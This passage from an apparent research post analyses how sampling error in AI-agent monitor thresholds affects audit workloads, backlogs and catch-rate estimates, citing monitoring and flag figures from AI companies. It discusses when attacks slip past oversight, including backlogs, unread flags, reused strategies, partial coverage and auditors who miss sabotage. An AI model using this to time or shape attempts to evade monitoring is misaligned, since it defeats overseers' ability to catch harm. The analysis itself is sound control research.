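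After a week, most of the uncertainty is gone, but the operator still has the extra 250 audits to do. It may have hired and trained auditors months earlier based on the 1% target. It could raise the threshold, but a catch rate that evaluators measured at the old threshold would no longer apply. A high count could also have other causes, such as live work that differs from the calibration sample, and the operator can't tell these from an unlucky threshold by the count alone.

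Two complications make the workload less predictable than the formula suggests. First, trajectories within a week are often related, for example when one team sends an agent the same kind of task all week. This multiplies the variance from weekly chance by the design effect. With the design effect of 3.7 from the earlier example, the standard deviation from weekly chance would be about 60 audits rather than 31. Second, the number of trajectories varies from week to week. If its standard deviation is 10%, this adds a standard deviation of about 100 audits, three times as much as binomial chance. The combined standard deviation still rises only from 316 to about 333, because threshold error is much larger than the other sources of variation.

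### How a backlog grows

Suppose that the true rate is 1.25% and that audit capacity is 1,100 a week, 10% more than the plan. The monitor flags about 1,250 trajectories a week, auditors read 1,100, and 150 are left over. Writing $B_t$ for the backlog at the end of week $t$, $X_t$ for the week's flags and $C$ for capacity,

$$B_t = \max(0,\; B_{t-1} + X_t - C).$$

The backlog reaches 1,500 flags after ten weeks and 7,800 after a year. Auditors who start with the oldest flags would by then be auditing ones raised about seven weeks earlier, which is late if the agent has been doing something harmful. At ten minutes an audit, keeping up with new flags would take only 25 more hours of auditing a week.

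Other true rates, with the same capacity of 1,100, give very different backlogs:

| True flag rate | Chance that the true rate is higher | Flags a week | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 46% | 1,000 | Almost none | Negligible |
| 1.1% | 34% | 1,100 | About 190 | About a day |
| 1.25% | 20% | 1,250 | 7,800 | 7 weeks |
| 1.5% | 7% | 1,500 | 20,800 | 19 weeks |
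| 2.0% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 46,800 | 43 weeks |

At 1.1%, flags match capacity on average, and a backlog forms only because the number of flags varies randomly from week to week. Auditors can't carry unused hours over from a quiet week, so flags slowly accumulate. Above 1.1%, the backlog grows by a fixed amount every week. An operator with 10% spare capacity therefore has about a one-in-three chance of a backlog that never clears by itself.

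Clearing a backlog takes more capacity than preventing one. After ten weeks at a true rate of 1.25%, raising capacity from 1,100 to 1,250 a week would only stop the backlog from growing. With a capacity of 1,400, the auditors would need another ten weeks to clear the 1,500 waiting trajectories. They could instead read the newest flags first, which keeps the wait short for the flags they reach. This would leave about 12% of flags permanently unread, and the effect on the safety estimate would depend on which ones they skip.

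Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review bottleneck of this kind at the company in the spring of 2026, though threshold error did not cause it. Automated reviews flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning, and a person had to judge each one. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. Few operators of live agents could stop new work for a month while reviewers caught up. Most would have to find more auditors, raise the threshold or leave some flags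 unread.

### Evidence from industrial control charts

Factories have dealt with estimated alarm limits for about a century. The statistician Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924. It tracks a measurement, such as the average width of a few parts taken off the line, and raises an alarm when the measurement falls outside set limits. If the process is running properly, the data are normally distributed and the limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean, 0.27% of samples, or about one in 370, cause a false alarm.

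Those figures assume that the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation. In practice, the engineer estimates them from a reference sample, which serves as a calibration sample. The standard advice is to use 20 to 40 groups of about five units each. Quesenberry found this too few and recommended around 300 observations for charts that plot single units, according to *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020). The larger sample was meant to make a chart behave on average as it would with known parameters.

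This average is over all the engineers who might have drawn such a sample. Each of them has one sample, one set of limits and one false-alarm rate, which can be far from the average. When later researchers accounted for this spread between users, the number of observations required rose steeply. For charts that monitor variability, Does and colleagues cite a total closer to several thousand than several hundred. Likewise, the threshold in the running example is almost exactly on target on average but could easily be well off in any one deployment.

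Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation*, give an exact formula for a chart that signals when the spread within a group of units is too large. Let $W$ be the estimated standard deviation divided by the true one, and let $\alpha$ be the intended false-alarm rate. For groups of $g$ units and normal data, the actual rate is

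$$1 - F\!\left(W^2 q_{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $g-1$ degrees of freedom and $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of that distribution exceeds.

With groups of five and an intended false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an engineer who underestimates the standard deviation by 10% gets a rate of 1.7%, or one false alarm in every 59 groups instead of one in 200. An engineer who overestimates it by 10% gets one in about 800. Errors of this size are common when the reference sample has 25 groups. For a sample of that size, the formula gives a central 90% range of about 0.10% to 2.1% for the false-alarm rate, so two engineers who followed the same instructions could easily have rates that differ by a factor of ten.

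The running example's range, 0.54% to 1.57%, is much narrower because its operator has ten trajectories above the threshold. The 25 groups contain hardly any information about the top 0.5% of groups, so the engineer has to rely on the normal distribution to place the limit. If that distribution is wrong, it would add model error to the sampling error. Goedhart and colleagues report that an engineer would need several hundred or several thousand groups to guarantee a reasonable false-alarm rate for most users without adjusting the limits. Earlier advice, which considered only the average, recommended about 75 groups of five.

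Overruns can also change how people respond to alarms. According to Does and colleagues, false alarms waste time and effort, and too many of them can lead people to ignore the chart's signals altogether. A threshold that sends auditors a quarter more honest work also gives them more practice at dismissing flags. The backlog calculation may therefore understate the harm, because it assumes that auditors read every flag with equal care however many there are. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives when the environments were in fact flawed, which left them in training for longer, though this isn't evidence that overload caused the mistakes.

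### Flag and review volumes at AI companies

AI companies have published some figures on how much their monitors flag and how much their staff read. These figures are useful for judging how much work a given error in a flag rate would create, but none of them measures threshold error. Measuring it would require a target flag rate, a calibration sample of known size, and the realised flag rate on later honest work.

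The largest figure comes from Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, and flagging a quarter more would have sent another 2.3 million to the second stage. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so its flag rate didn't come from a threshold on suspicion scores. Anthropic made the search broad on purpose, after an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set with internet access that included a fourth incident. The broad search found the same four incidents, which comprised seven evaluation runs, and no others of similar or greater severity. That is about one serious run for every 1.3 million flags.

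Anthropic's routine monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude is closer to the running example. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the sampling rates from the company's August 2026 report, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets them out by type of traffic:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking, from common agent software | Response only | All |
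| Other responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Remaining traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also checks everything the response-only monitor flags. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so the low rates at the bottom of the table may be out of date.

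Sampling cuts the workload but doesn't make the threshold more accurate. If the operator in the running example monitored 0.2% of its traffic, it would expect two flags a week instead of 1,000. The standard deviation from threshold error would still be 31% of the expected count. Random weekly variation would contribute a separate standard deviation of about 70%, since the operator could easily get no flags or four when it expects two.

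Anthropic's April 2026 risk update reports that its first-stage response-only monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic. The first-stage monitor that also reads prompts flagged 0.3% early in the internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview, and 1% after the company switched to a version of this monitor that reasons before it answers. Some of the difference between the 0.3% and 1% rates may be due to changes in the traffic between those stages of the deployment. In the running example, the same increase would raise the workload from 300 audits a week to 1,000. Sampling error in a thousand calibration trajectories is unlikely to cause nearly so large a change, and an operator that changes its monitor should expect to recalibrate.

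People see very little of what the first stage flags. For the monitor that reads prompts, the update describes a second stage that removes 95% of the flags and summarises the rest, so about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. By August the second stage was far more selective, and thezvi puts its reduction in false positives at about 185-fold, compared with 20-fold for a filter that removes 95%. Anthropic also said in April that it regularly changed the filters without testing how many real problems they removed.

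OpenAI sends the more severe alerts from its internal coding agents to human reviewers within 30 minutes. If the running example's flags arrived evenly around the clock, there would be about three every half hour. Chance alone would give that count a standard deviation of 1.7, or 58% of the expected number, compared with 31% from threshold error. Reviewers with a 30-minute deadline therefore need spare capacity for random bursts even if the threshold is perfect. If they had a week to respond, they would mainly need to know the true flag rate.

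At Anthropic, the last stage of review looks more like a fixed-budget operation. The second stage picks out the most concerning actions, and researchers read a roughly constant number of trajectories. If the first stage flagged a quarter more honest work than intended, researchers would probably still read about 50 trajectories a week, and the extra flags could displace real problems from that set.

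## From threshold error to the safety estimate

With a single attack attempt and perfect auditors, the safety estimate is the catch rate. Its accuracy depends on whether auditors read live trajectories down to the same score that evaluators used when they measured the catch rate.

### Catch rates at a frozen threshold

Suppose the operator in the running example freezes its threshold. Evaluators then have the agent attempt 200 attacks, and 150 score above the threshold, a catch rate of 75%. Because the threshold is fixed, the number of attacks that score above it is binomial. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/200}$, or 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of ±6.0 points.

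That calculation does not use the honest flag rate. An unlucky calibration sample does change the catch rate. The central 90% range for the true flag rate is 0.54% to 1.57%, which corresponds to catch rates from 67% to 80%. But the evaluators' attacks face the same threshold as live attacks, so evaluators measure the threshold's actual catch rate. If auditors read every flag, this measurement stays valid no matter how far the flag rate is from 1%.

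Medical laboratories often work this way. *Development and evaluation of low-volume tests to detect and characterize antibodies* set thresholds for a COVID-19 antibody test partly from blood samples taken before the pandemic. One threshold was the 99th centile of those samples, so that 1% of people who had never had the disease would test positive. The study then applied the chosen thresholds in a separate blind evaluation and used exact binomial intervals. For 150 catches out of 200, such an interval would run from about 68% to 81%.

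*Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* explains that exact binomial intervals are accurate only if the threshold was set using an independent data set. The researchers had used the same samples to set the threshold and calculate the intervals. To limit the resulting error, they considered only thresholds a whole number of standard deviations above the mean of the negative samples, which left little room to pick one that happened to suit the data. An evaluator who tries several thresholds on the same 200 attacks and reports only the one with the best result has the same problem, and the binomial margin doesn't account for it.

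Evaluators can make attacks more common in the test than they are in deployment. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek et al., 2020) points out that neither the catch rate nor the flag rate depends on how common attacks are, and advises building a test set that measures both precisely. If one live trajectory in 20,000 were an attack, a test with a realistic mix would need four million trajectories to include 200 attacks.

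### Catch rates under a fixed budget

Now suppose auditors read the highest-scoring 1% of live trajectories each week. In the running example, this puts the live cut-off very close to 2.33, where the catch rate is 75%. But the evaluators measure the catch rate at the calibration threshold. If the true flag rate there is 1.57%, they will find a catch rate of about 80%, 5 points higher than live auditing achieves. If the true flag rate is 0.54%, they will find a catch rate of about 67%, 8 points lower than live auditing achieves.

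Let $R(f)$ be the catch rate on the ROC curve at honest flag rate $f$, let $\alpha$ be the target rate, and let $\hat{c}$ be the share of test attacks above the calibration threshold, whose true flag rate is $f$. The operator wants to know $R(\alpha)$. The error in its estimate has two parts:

$$\hat{c} - R(\alpha) = \underbrace{\hat{c} - R(f)}_{\text{chance in the attack sample}} + \underbrace{R(f) - R(\alpha)}_{\text{threshold error}}.$$

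The first part is the binomial error described earlier, which has a variance of about $c(1-c)/n_1$ for $n_1$ attacks and a catch rate of $c = R(\alpha)$.

For the second part, approximate the ROC curve near $\alpha$ by a straight line with slope $s$. An error of $f - \alpha$ in the flag rate then causes an error of about $s(f - \alpha)$ in the catch rate. With $n_0$ honest trajectories in the calibration sample, the Beta distribution gives $f$ a variance of about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n_0$, so the second part has a variance of $s^2$ times that. Whatever the threshold, chance in the attack sample averages out to zero, which makes the two parts uncorrelated and lets us add their variances:

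$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{c}] \approx \frac{c(1-c)}{n_1} + s^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n_0}.$$

The slope has a useful interpretation. Lowering the threshold by a tiny amount adds a few attacks and a few honest trajectories to the flagged set, in proportion to the two score densities at that point. The slope is the ratio of those densities, which is also the likelihood ratio at the threshold, meaning how many times likelier an attack is to get that score than an honest trajectory. For the running example's two normal distributions,

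$$s = \frac{\phi(\tau - 3)}{\phi(\tau)} = e^{3\tau - 4.5},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. At $\tau = 2.33$ the slope is about 11.9, so an error of 0.1 points in the flag rate shifts the catch rate by about 1.2 points.

With 200 attacks and 1,000 honest trajectories, the attack sample contributes a standard deviation of 3.1 points and threshold error contributes 3.8. Together they give a standard deviation of 4.8 points and a 95% margin of ±9.5. An evaluator who ignored threshold error would report ±6.0, and that interval would contain the true catch rate only about 78% of the time. The estimate is about as precise as one from 80 attacks at a threshold known to flag exactly 1%.

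The slope depends heavily on the target rate:

| Target rate | Catch rate | ROC slope | Margin from attacks alone | Margin with threshold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 66% | 25.2 | ±6.5 points | ±12.8 points |
| 1% | 75% | 11.9 | ±6.0 points | ±9.5 points |
| 2% | 83% | 5.3 | ±5.2 points | ±6.9 points |
| 5% | 91% | 1.5 | ±3.9 points | ±4.4 points |

Threshold error adds little to the margin at a 5% target but nearly doubles it at 0.5%. The formula also starts to become unreliable at 0.5%, because only five calibration trajectories are above the threshold. Even at 1%, the straight line only roughly fits the ROC curve. The line gives a central 90% range of catch rates from 69% to 81%, while the curve gives 67% to 80% because it is steeper to the left of the target than to the right.

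The slope also depends on monitor quality. With normal scores of equal spread, the slope at a given target flag rate is greatest when the monitor catches half of all attacks, and at a 1% target it is then about 15. If attacks scored 4 on average instead of 3, the monitor would catch 95% of them at a 1% flag rate and the slope would be only 3.7. A very poor monitor also has a fairly low slope, because few attacks score near the threshold.

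The formula also shows that adding honest trajectories would help more than adding attacks. Doubling the number of attacks would reduce the margin from ±9.5 to ±8.5 points, while doubling the number of honest trajectories would reduce it to ±7.9. Even with unlimited attacks, the margin would be ±7.4. The two sources of error are equal when there are about 7.5 honest trajectories for every attack, or about 1,500 for 200 attacks. Honest trajectories are usually much easier to collect than realistic attacks, so it makes sense to collect well over 1,500. With 10,000, the margin would be ±6.4.

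After launch, the operator can remove most of the threshold error with almost no extra work by using the first week of live trajectories to find where the top 1% begins. With 100,000 trajectories, chance variation in that cut-off shifts the estimated catch rate by only about 0.4 points. If the evaluators kept the scores of their 200 attacks, they can recount how many exceed the live cut-off, and the margin returns to about ±6.0 points. This works only while attacks are too rare to affect the live cut-off, and it comes too late to inform the decision about whether to launch.

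### Sensitivity at a fixed specificity

Medical statisticians worked on this problem decades before anyone monitored AI agents. They call the catch rate "sensitivity" and the share of healthy people who test negative "specificity". In their terms, a catch rate at a 1% flag rate is the sensitivity at 99% specificity, with the cut-off estimated from a sample of healthy people.

Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, trace the solution to Linnet (1987), in *Comparison of quantitative diagnostic tests*. They report that Linnet showed that intervals which treat the estimated cut-off as exact can contain the true sensitivity far less often than they should. To correct this, Linnet added a second term, the variance of the cut-off multiplied by the squared density of patients' scores at the cut-off. The variance of a sample quantile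 is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/n_0$ divided by the squared density of healthy people's scores at the same point. The ratio of the two squared densities is the squared likelihood ratio, which gives the formula above. Koopmeiners and Feng (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves*, later derived the same variance for studies whose results are analysed partway through, extending a proof by Hsieh and Turnbull (1996).

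To use the formula, the evaluator has to estimate the slope, which can be difficult. Zhou and Qin report that Linnet's interval can perform badly when the density estimates are poor, especially if scores aren't normally distributed. Other researchers had therefore turned to the bootstrap. In the basic version, the analyst draws new samples with replacement from the patients and from the healthy people, sets the cut-off again on each new healthy sample, and records how much the sensitivity varies. This variation includes the threshold error, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the slope.

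Bootstrap intervals can also be unreliable in small samples. Zhou and Qin compared a widely recommended bootstrap interval with their own versions, which in effect add about two detected and two missed patients to the data before computing the sensitivity. The intervals were meant to contain the true sensitivity 95% of the time. In simulations with 20 people in each group, a specificity of 80% and a true sensitivity of 93%, the older interval did so 71% of the time, and the better of the new ones did so 93% of the time. Even the better one was unsatisfactory in small samples when the true sensitivity was 95% or more.

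One of their examples used 21 patients with melanoma and 51 with harmless moles, whom doctors had examined with a skin microscope. At 90% specificity, the sensitivity was 71%. Zhou and Qin's preferred 95% interval was 29% to 93%, while the binomial formula alone would give about 52% to 91%. The older bootstrap method gave 100% to 100%, which doesn't contain the estimate. Only about five of the 51 harmless moles can have been above the cut-off, so it isn't surprising that the methods disagreed.

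The slope is hard to estimate at an audit threshold because it changes quickly at low flag rates. The natural estimate takes the catch rates at flag rates slightly below and above the target, then divides the difference in catch rate by the difference in flag rate. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (Li and Yu, 2026) shows why this fails far out in the tail. The paper studies randomised experiments, where the ROC curve gives the share of treated people who exceed a given top fraction of the untreated. Its simulations use points $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each side of the target, where $n$ is the total sample size. With the running example's 1,200 trajectories, that distance is 2.9 percentage points, so the lower point for a 1% target would be at a negative flag rate.

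Their alternative compares the catch rate at the target with the catch rate at half the target:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{\log \hat{R}(\alpha) - \log \hat{R}(\alpha/2)}{\log 2}, \qquad \hat{s} = \hat{\gamma}\,\frac{\hat{R}(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}$ measures how fast the catch rate falls, relative to the flag rate, as the threshold rises. In the running example the true catch rates at 1% and 0.5% are 75% and 66%, which give $\hat{\gamma} \approx 0.17$ and a slope of about 13.1. That is 10% too high, and it would widen the margin from ±9.5 to ±10.1 points. A small error on the cautious side seems acceptable. (A real estimate would be noisier, since evaluators would have to estimate both catch rates, and the threshold for the lower one would depend on only five honest trajectories.)

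Li and Yu's simulations included flag rates from 0.4% to 1.3%. At those rates, intervals based on this slope contained the true value at least 97% of the time, compared with 88% to 94% for intervals based on a ratio of estimated densities. But the simulated curves were much flatter than a monitor's. At a flag rate of 1.3%, the equivalent of the catch rate was only 2%. The results are encouraging for audit thresholds, but someone should repeat the test on steep curves before relying on them.

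Applying the method to an online learning experiment in Ecuador shows how large threshold error can be in real data. About 1.7% of students in a prize lottery studied more than the cut-off for the top 1% of the 1,961 students in the comparison group, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0% to 2.5%. With 3,936 lottery students, chance in that group alone would give a margin of only ±0.4 points, so uncertainty about the cut-off roughly doubled the margin.

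All these formulas assume continuous scores near the cut-off, but many monitors don't produce them. Li and Yu handle ties by counting only a fraction of the trajectories with exactly the cut-off score, so that the flag rate exactly matches the target. A fixed-budget operator does the same thing if it picks at random among tied trajectories until the budget runs out. Suppose a monitor gives its top score of 10 to 0.4% of honest trajectories and 50% of attacks, and a 9 to 3% of honest trajectories and 30% of attacks. A 1% budget covers all the 10s and a fifth of the 9s. The catch rate is $50\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 56\%$, and the slope is the likelihood ratio for a score of 9, $30\% / 3\% = 10$.

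Evaluators should also say whether a reported catch rate assumes a frozen threshold or a fixed audit budget, because the uncertainty can differ. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) give an example in *pROC*, a paper on a software package for ROC analysis. They used a clinical scale to predict which of 141 patients with bleeding around the brain would do badly. At a fixed threshold, the 95% interval was 26% to 54% for sensitivity (the catch rate) and 89% to 99% for specificity. They warn against quoting this sensitivity interval without the one for specificity. At a fixed specificity of 90%, the calculation that suits a fixed audit budget, the interval for sensitivity was 33% to 69%. Some of the difference arises because the fixed threshold probably had a specificity above 90%.

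### Several attempts

An agent that attempts one harmful action may well attempt more. Suppose it makes five attempts and each has the same chance $c$ of being caught, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{all caught}) = c^5, \qquad P(\text{none caught}) = (1-c)^5.$$

The safety estimate for a given monitor depends on the assumed attack. At a catch rate of 75% per attempt or step, if there are five attempts and missing any one counts as a failure, the safety estimate is the chance of catching all five, which is 24%. If the harm requires five steps and catching one is enough to expose the plan, the estimate is the chance of catching at least one, which is 99.9%.

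The safety estimate also depends on when auditors read the flags. If they read each flag before the next attempt and the operator shuts the agent down at the first catch, only the first attempt has to be caught, and the safety estimate is 75% however many attempts the agent would have made. The 24% figure applies when all five attempts take place before the first audit, which a seven-week backlog makes much more likely.

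The effect of a threshold error on the safety estimate grows with the number of attempts because all five attempts face the same threshold. Over the 90% range of catch rates that evaluators might measure, 67% to 80%, the computed chance of catching all five attempts rises from 14% to 33%. The computed chance of catching none falls from 0.37% to 0.03%, about a twelvefold range. This range is proportionally wider because an error of one percentage point is 1.3% of a 75% catch rate but 4% of a 25% miss rate. Raising either rate to the fifth power multiplies its relative error by about five.

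These results assume that attempts are independent, which is unlikely when the same agent makes them. An agent may reuse a trick, and a monitor that misses the trick once will probably miss it again. At the extreme, the monitor catches all five attempts or none, so the chance of detection is the same for five attempts as for one.

For a case in between, suppose that the chance of catching an attack varies from one strategy to another, and that the agent uses one strategy for all five attempts. If that chance follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1, the average catch rate is still 75%, and the correlation between two attempts is 0.2. The probabilities are

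$$P(\text{all caught}) = \frac{3 \cdot 4 \cdot 5 \cdot 6 \cdot 7}{4 \cdot 5 \cdot 6 \cdot 7 \cdot 8} = \frac{3}{8}, \qquad P(\text{none caught}) = \frac{1 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 \cdot 5}{4 \cdot 5 \cdot 6 \cdot 7 \cdot 8} = \frac{1}{56}.$$

The table repeats the calculation at both ends of the range with the same correlation.

| Correlation between attempts | Average catch rate | All five caught | None caught |
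|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 14% | 0.37% |
| 0 | 75% | 24% | 0.10% |
| 0 | 80% | 33% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 27% | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 38% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 47% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.2 reduces the twelvefold range to about threefold. It also makes the chance of catching none of the attempts about 18 times higher at the same average catch rate, a larger change than threshold error causes anywhere in the 90% range. So if the safety estimate depends on catching at least one of several attempts, the evaluator should probably check the independence assumption before worrying about threshold error. Assuming independence overstates safety in that case, but understates it when every attempt must be caught.

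The same correlation affects the evaluators' own sample. If their 200 attacks came from 20 strategies with ten attempts each, a correlation of 0.2 would give a design effect of 2.8, and the sample would be equivalent to about 71 independent attacks. The margin of error on the catch rate at a 1% flag rate would grow from ±9.5 to about ±12.4 points. Evaluators can estimate the correlation only if they record which strategy each attack used, and an estimate from 20 strategies will be rough.

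### Flags that nobody audits

A catch rate measured at a frozen threshold is valid only if auditors read every flag. Suppose the true flag rate is 1.57%, at the top of the 90% range, and the auditors can complete 1,000 audits a week. The monitor then raises about 1,570 flags a week. It still flags 80% of attacks, as the evaluators measured, but about 570 flagged trajectories go unread each week.

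If auditors choose which flags to read at random, each flagged attack has a 64% chance of being read, so the effective catch rate is $0.80 \times 0.64$, or about 51%. If they read the same number of flags but start with the highest scores, the 1,000 they read are the top 1% of trajectories, and the effective catch rate is 75%.

| True flag rate | Flags a week | Catch rate at the threshold | Effective catch rate, random choice | Effective catch rate, highest scores first |
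|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 540 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.0% | 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25% | 1,250 | 78% | 62% | 75% |
| 1.57% | 1,570 | 80% | 51% | 75% |
| 2.0% | 2,000 | 83% | 41% | 75% |

When flags exceed the audit budget and auditors choose among them at random, lowering the threshold raises the catch rate measured in evaluation but reduces the share of attacks that auditors catch in practice. The extra flags are less likely to be attacks than the higher-scoring ones, but they are just as likely to be audited. For flag rates $f$ above the budget $\alpha$, the effective catch rate is $\alpha R(f)/f$, where $R(f)$ is the share of attacks flagged. $R(f)/f$ falls as $f$ rises on any ROC curve that gets steadily flatter to the right.

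Many ordinary rules for choosing which flags to read have much the same effect as choosing at random. Reading the newest flags first is close to random choice because a trajectory's arrival time normally has little to do with its score. In the earlier backlog example, with a true flag rate of 1.25%, this rule leaves 12% of flags unread, which cuts the catch rate from 78% to 68%.

If auditors read the highest scores first, a frozen threshold works much like a fixed budget. The evaluators' 80% catch rate no longer applies, and the operator should instead use the catch rate at the lowest score auditors reached that week, which is easy to record. In a quiet week, auditors could also continue below the threshold. In the first row of the table, they have time for 460 more audits, which would raise the catch rate from 67% to 75%.

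The 75% catch rate depends on how well the scores rank trajectories above the threshold. In the running example, a higher score always makes an attack more likely. If all the flagged trajectories had the same score, auditors would in effect be choosing at random, and the catch rate would return to 51%. It could fall further if honest security work tended to score higher than real attacks. Evaluators can check this by comparing the scores of flagged attacks with those of flagged honest trajectories. Ranking also helps less when a team must respond within minutes, because auditors can rank only the flags they already have, and at any moment there are very few.

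### Coverage and auditor accuracy

Two more things have to happen before anyone catches an attack. The monitor has to score the trajectory in the first place, and the auditor who reads it has to recognise the attack. If $m$ is the share of attack trajectories that the monitor scores, $q$ the share of flagged attacks that auditors read, and $a$ the share of those that they recognise, the effective catch rate is

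$$c_{\text{eff}} = m \times c \times q \times a.$$

If coverage is 90%, the catch rate is 75%, and auditors read every flag and recognise 90% of the attacks among them, the effective catch rate is about 61%. The chance of catching all of five independent attempts is then about 8%, compared with 24% under perfect coverage and perfect auditors.

Each factor has to describe the cases that pass the previous stage, so the relevant accuracy is the auditors' accuracy on flagged attacks, which may be more blatant than attacks in general. When the estimates of the factors are independent and their errors are small, their squared relative errors add. In the running example, the catch rate has a relative standard deviation of 6.5% (4.8 points out of 75). If auditors recognised 90 of 100 flagged attacks in a test, the relative standard deviation of their accuracy would be 3.3%. Together, these give a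 95% margin of about ±8.7 points around the 61% estimate, if the operator knows its coverage exactly.

Many safety estimates set $a$ to 1, which can be badly wrong. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at distinguishing sabotaged from honest research. If an operator knows only that its auditors recognise between half and nine tenths of flagged attacks, the effective catch rate in this example could be from 34% to 61% before any sampling error, and more calibration data would do little to narrow that range.

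Auditor accuracy also changes how much threshold error matters. Threshold error affects whether attacks that score close to the threshold are flagged, and these may be the hardest for people to recognise. If auditors would miss half of them anyway, an error in the flag rate shifts the effective catch rate by only half as much as the ROC slope implies.

Whether attempts escape independently also depends on how coverage is distributed. Suppose the monitor scores a random half of all trajectories and catches 75% of the attacks among them. Five independent attempts would all escape about 10% of the time. If the operator instead monitors half of its deployments completely and the other half not at all, average coverage is the same, but an agent in an unmonitored deployment escapes every time, so the overall chance that all five attempts escape is just over 50%.

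The unit of sampling matters for the same reason. In Anthropic's August figures, the monitor that reads prompts covered a quarter of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents. If the company sampled calls independently, the monitor would have a 94% chance of reading at least one call from an attack with ten such calls. If it sampled whole sessions, the chance would be 25%. Even with independent sampling, a call that the monitor reads may look harmless without the others.

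## Choosing a margin between audit overruns and missed attacks

An operator that knows its threshold may be off target can add a margin by raising the threshold to avoid audit overruns or lowering it to avoid missed attacks. A "conservative" threshold can therefore mean one high enough to prevent overruns, as the manager of the auditors would use the term, or one low enough to catch the promised share of attacks, as the person responsible for safety would.

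In the running example, suppose the audit manager wants 95% confidence that the true honest flag rate is at most 1%. The binomial sum derived earlier gives 93% confidence for a threshold at the 6th-highest calibration score and 97% for one at the 5th-highest, so the manager needs the 5th-highest. The safety lead has promised the 75% catch rate that goes with a 1% flag rate, and wants 95% confidence that the true honest flag rate is at least 1%, which requires a threshold at the 16th-highest score.

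| Threshold | Average flag rate | Audits a week | Catch rate at that flag rate | Chance that the true flag rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th-highest score | 0.5% | 500 | 66% | 3% |
| 10th-highest score | 1.0% | 1,000 | 75% | 46% |
| 16th-highest score | 1.6% | 1,600 | 80% | 95% |

The manager's threshold misses 34% of attacks and the safety lead's misses 20%. No threshold chosen from 1,000 trajectories satisfies both, though more calibration data brings their thresholds closer together. With 10,000 trajectories, the manager would use the 84th-highest score and the safety lead the 118th-highest. The manager's threshold would then have an average flag rate of 0.84% and miss 27% of attacks, while the safety lead's would have an average flag rate of 1.18% and miss 23%.

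These margins apply to a frozen threshold. With a fixed audit budget, auditors read the top 1% of live trajectories regardless of the calibration sample, so evaluators should apply the margin in the evaluation instead, and in the opposite direction. For a cautious safety estimate, they should measure the catch rate at the 5th-highest calibration score. They can be 97% confident that the live cut-off is lower than that score, in which case live auditing catches at least as large a share of attacks as measured. Measuring at the 16th-highest score would almost always overstate safety.

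### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one threshold

The 5th-highest score is a tolerance limit, a bound computed from a sample so that, with a stated confidence, at most a stated share of the population lies beyond it. The operator finds it by taking the largest rank $k$ for which the binomial sum gives at least a 95% chance that the true flag rate is within the cap. If the flag rate has a floor instead of a cap, the operator takes the smallest $k$ for which the sum is at most 5%.

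Ranks are whole numbers, so the confidence is usually higher than requested (97% instead of 95% here). Does and colleagues point to a method that interpolates between neighbouring scores to get closer to the requested level. When scores are tied, the operator has to flag trajectories exactly at the threshold for a floor, which is the opposite of the rule for a cap.

Split conformal prediction, a common method in machine learning, gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the flag rate averaged over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, and any rank $k$ with $k/(n+1) \le \alpha$ satisfies it. For 1,000 trajectories and a 1% target, the lowest threshold that qualifies is the 10th-highest score. The running example uses this threshold, and the true flag rate still exceeds 1% in 46% of samples. In Deng's factory test, the 15th-highest score would have met the average guarantee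 but had a 46% chance of exceeding the cap, compared with 3% for the stricter score that Deng used.

Engineers who design control charts face the same choice. Does and colleagues describe a "bias criterion", which sets a chart's average performance over reference samples, and an "exceedance criterion", which gives each chart a high probability of adequate performance. They strongly recommend the exceedance criterion because an engineer has only one chart.

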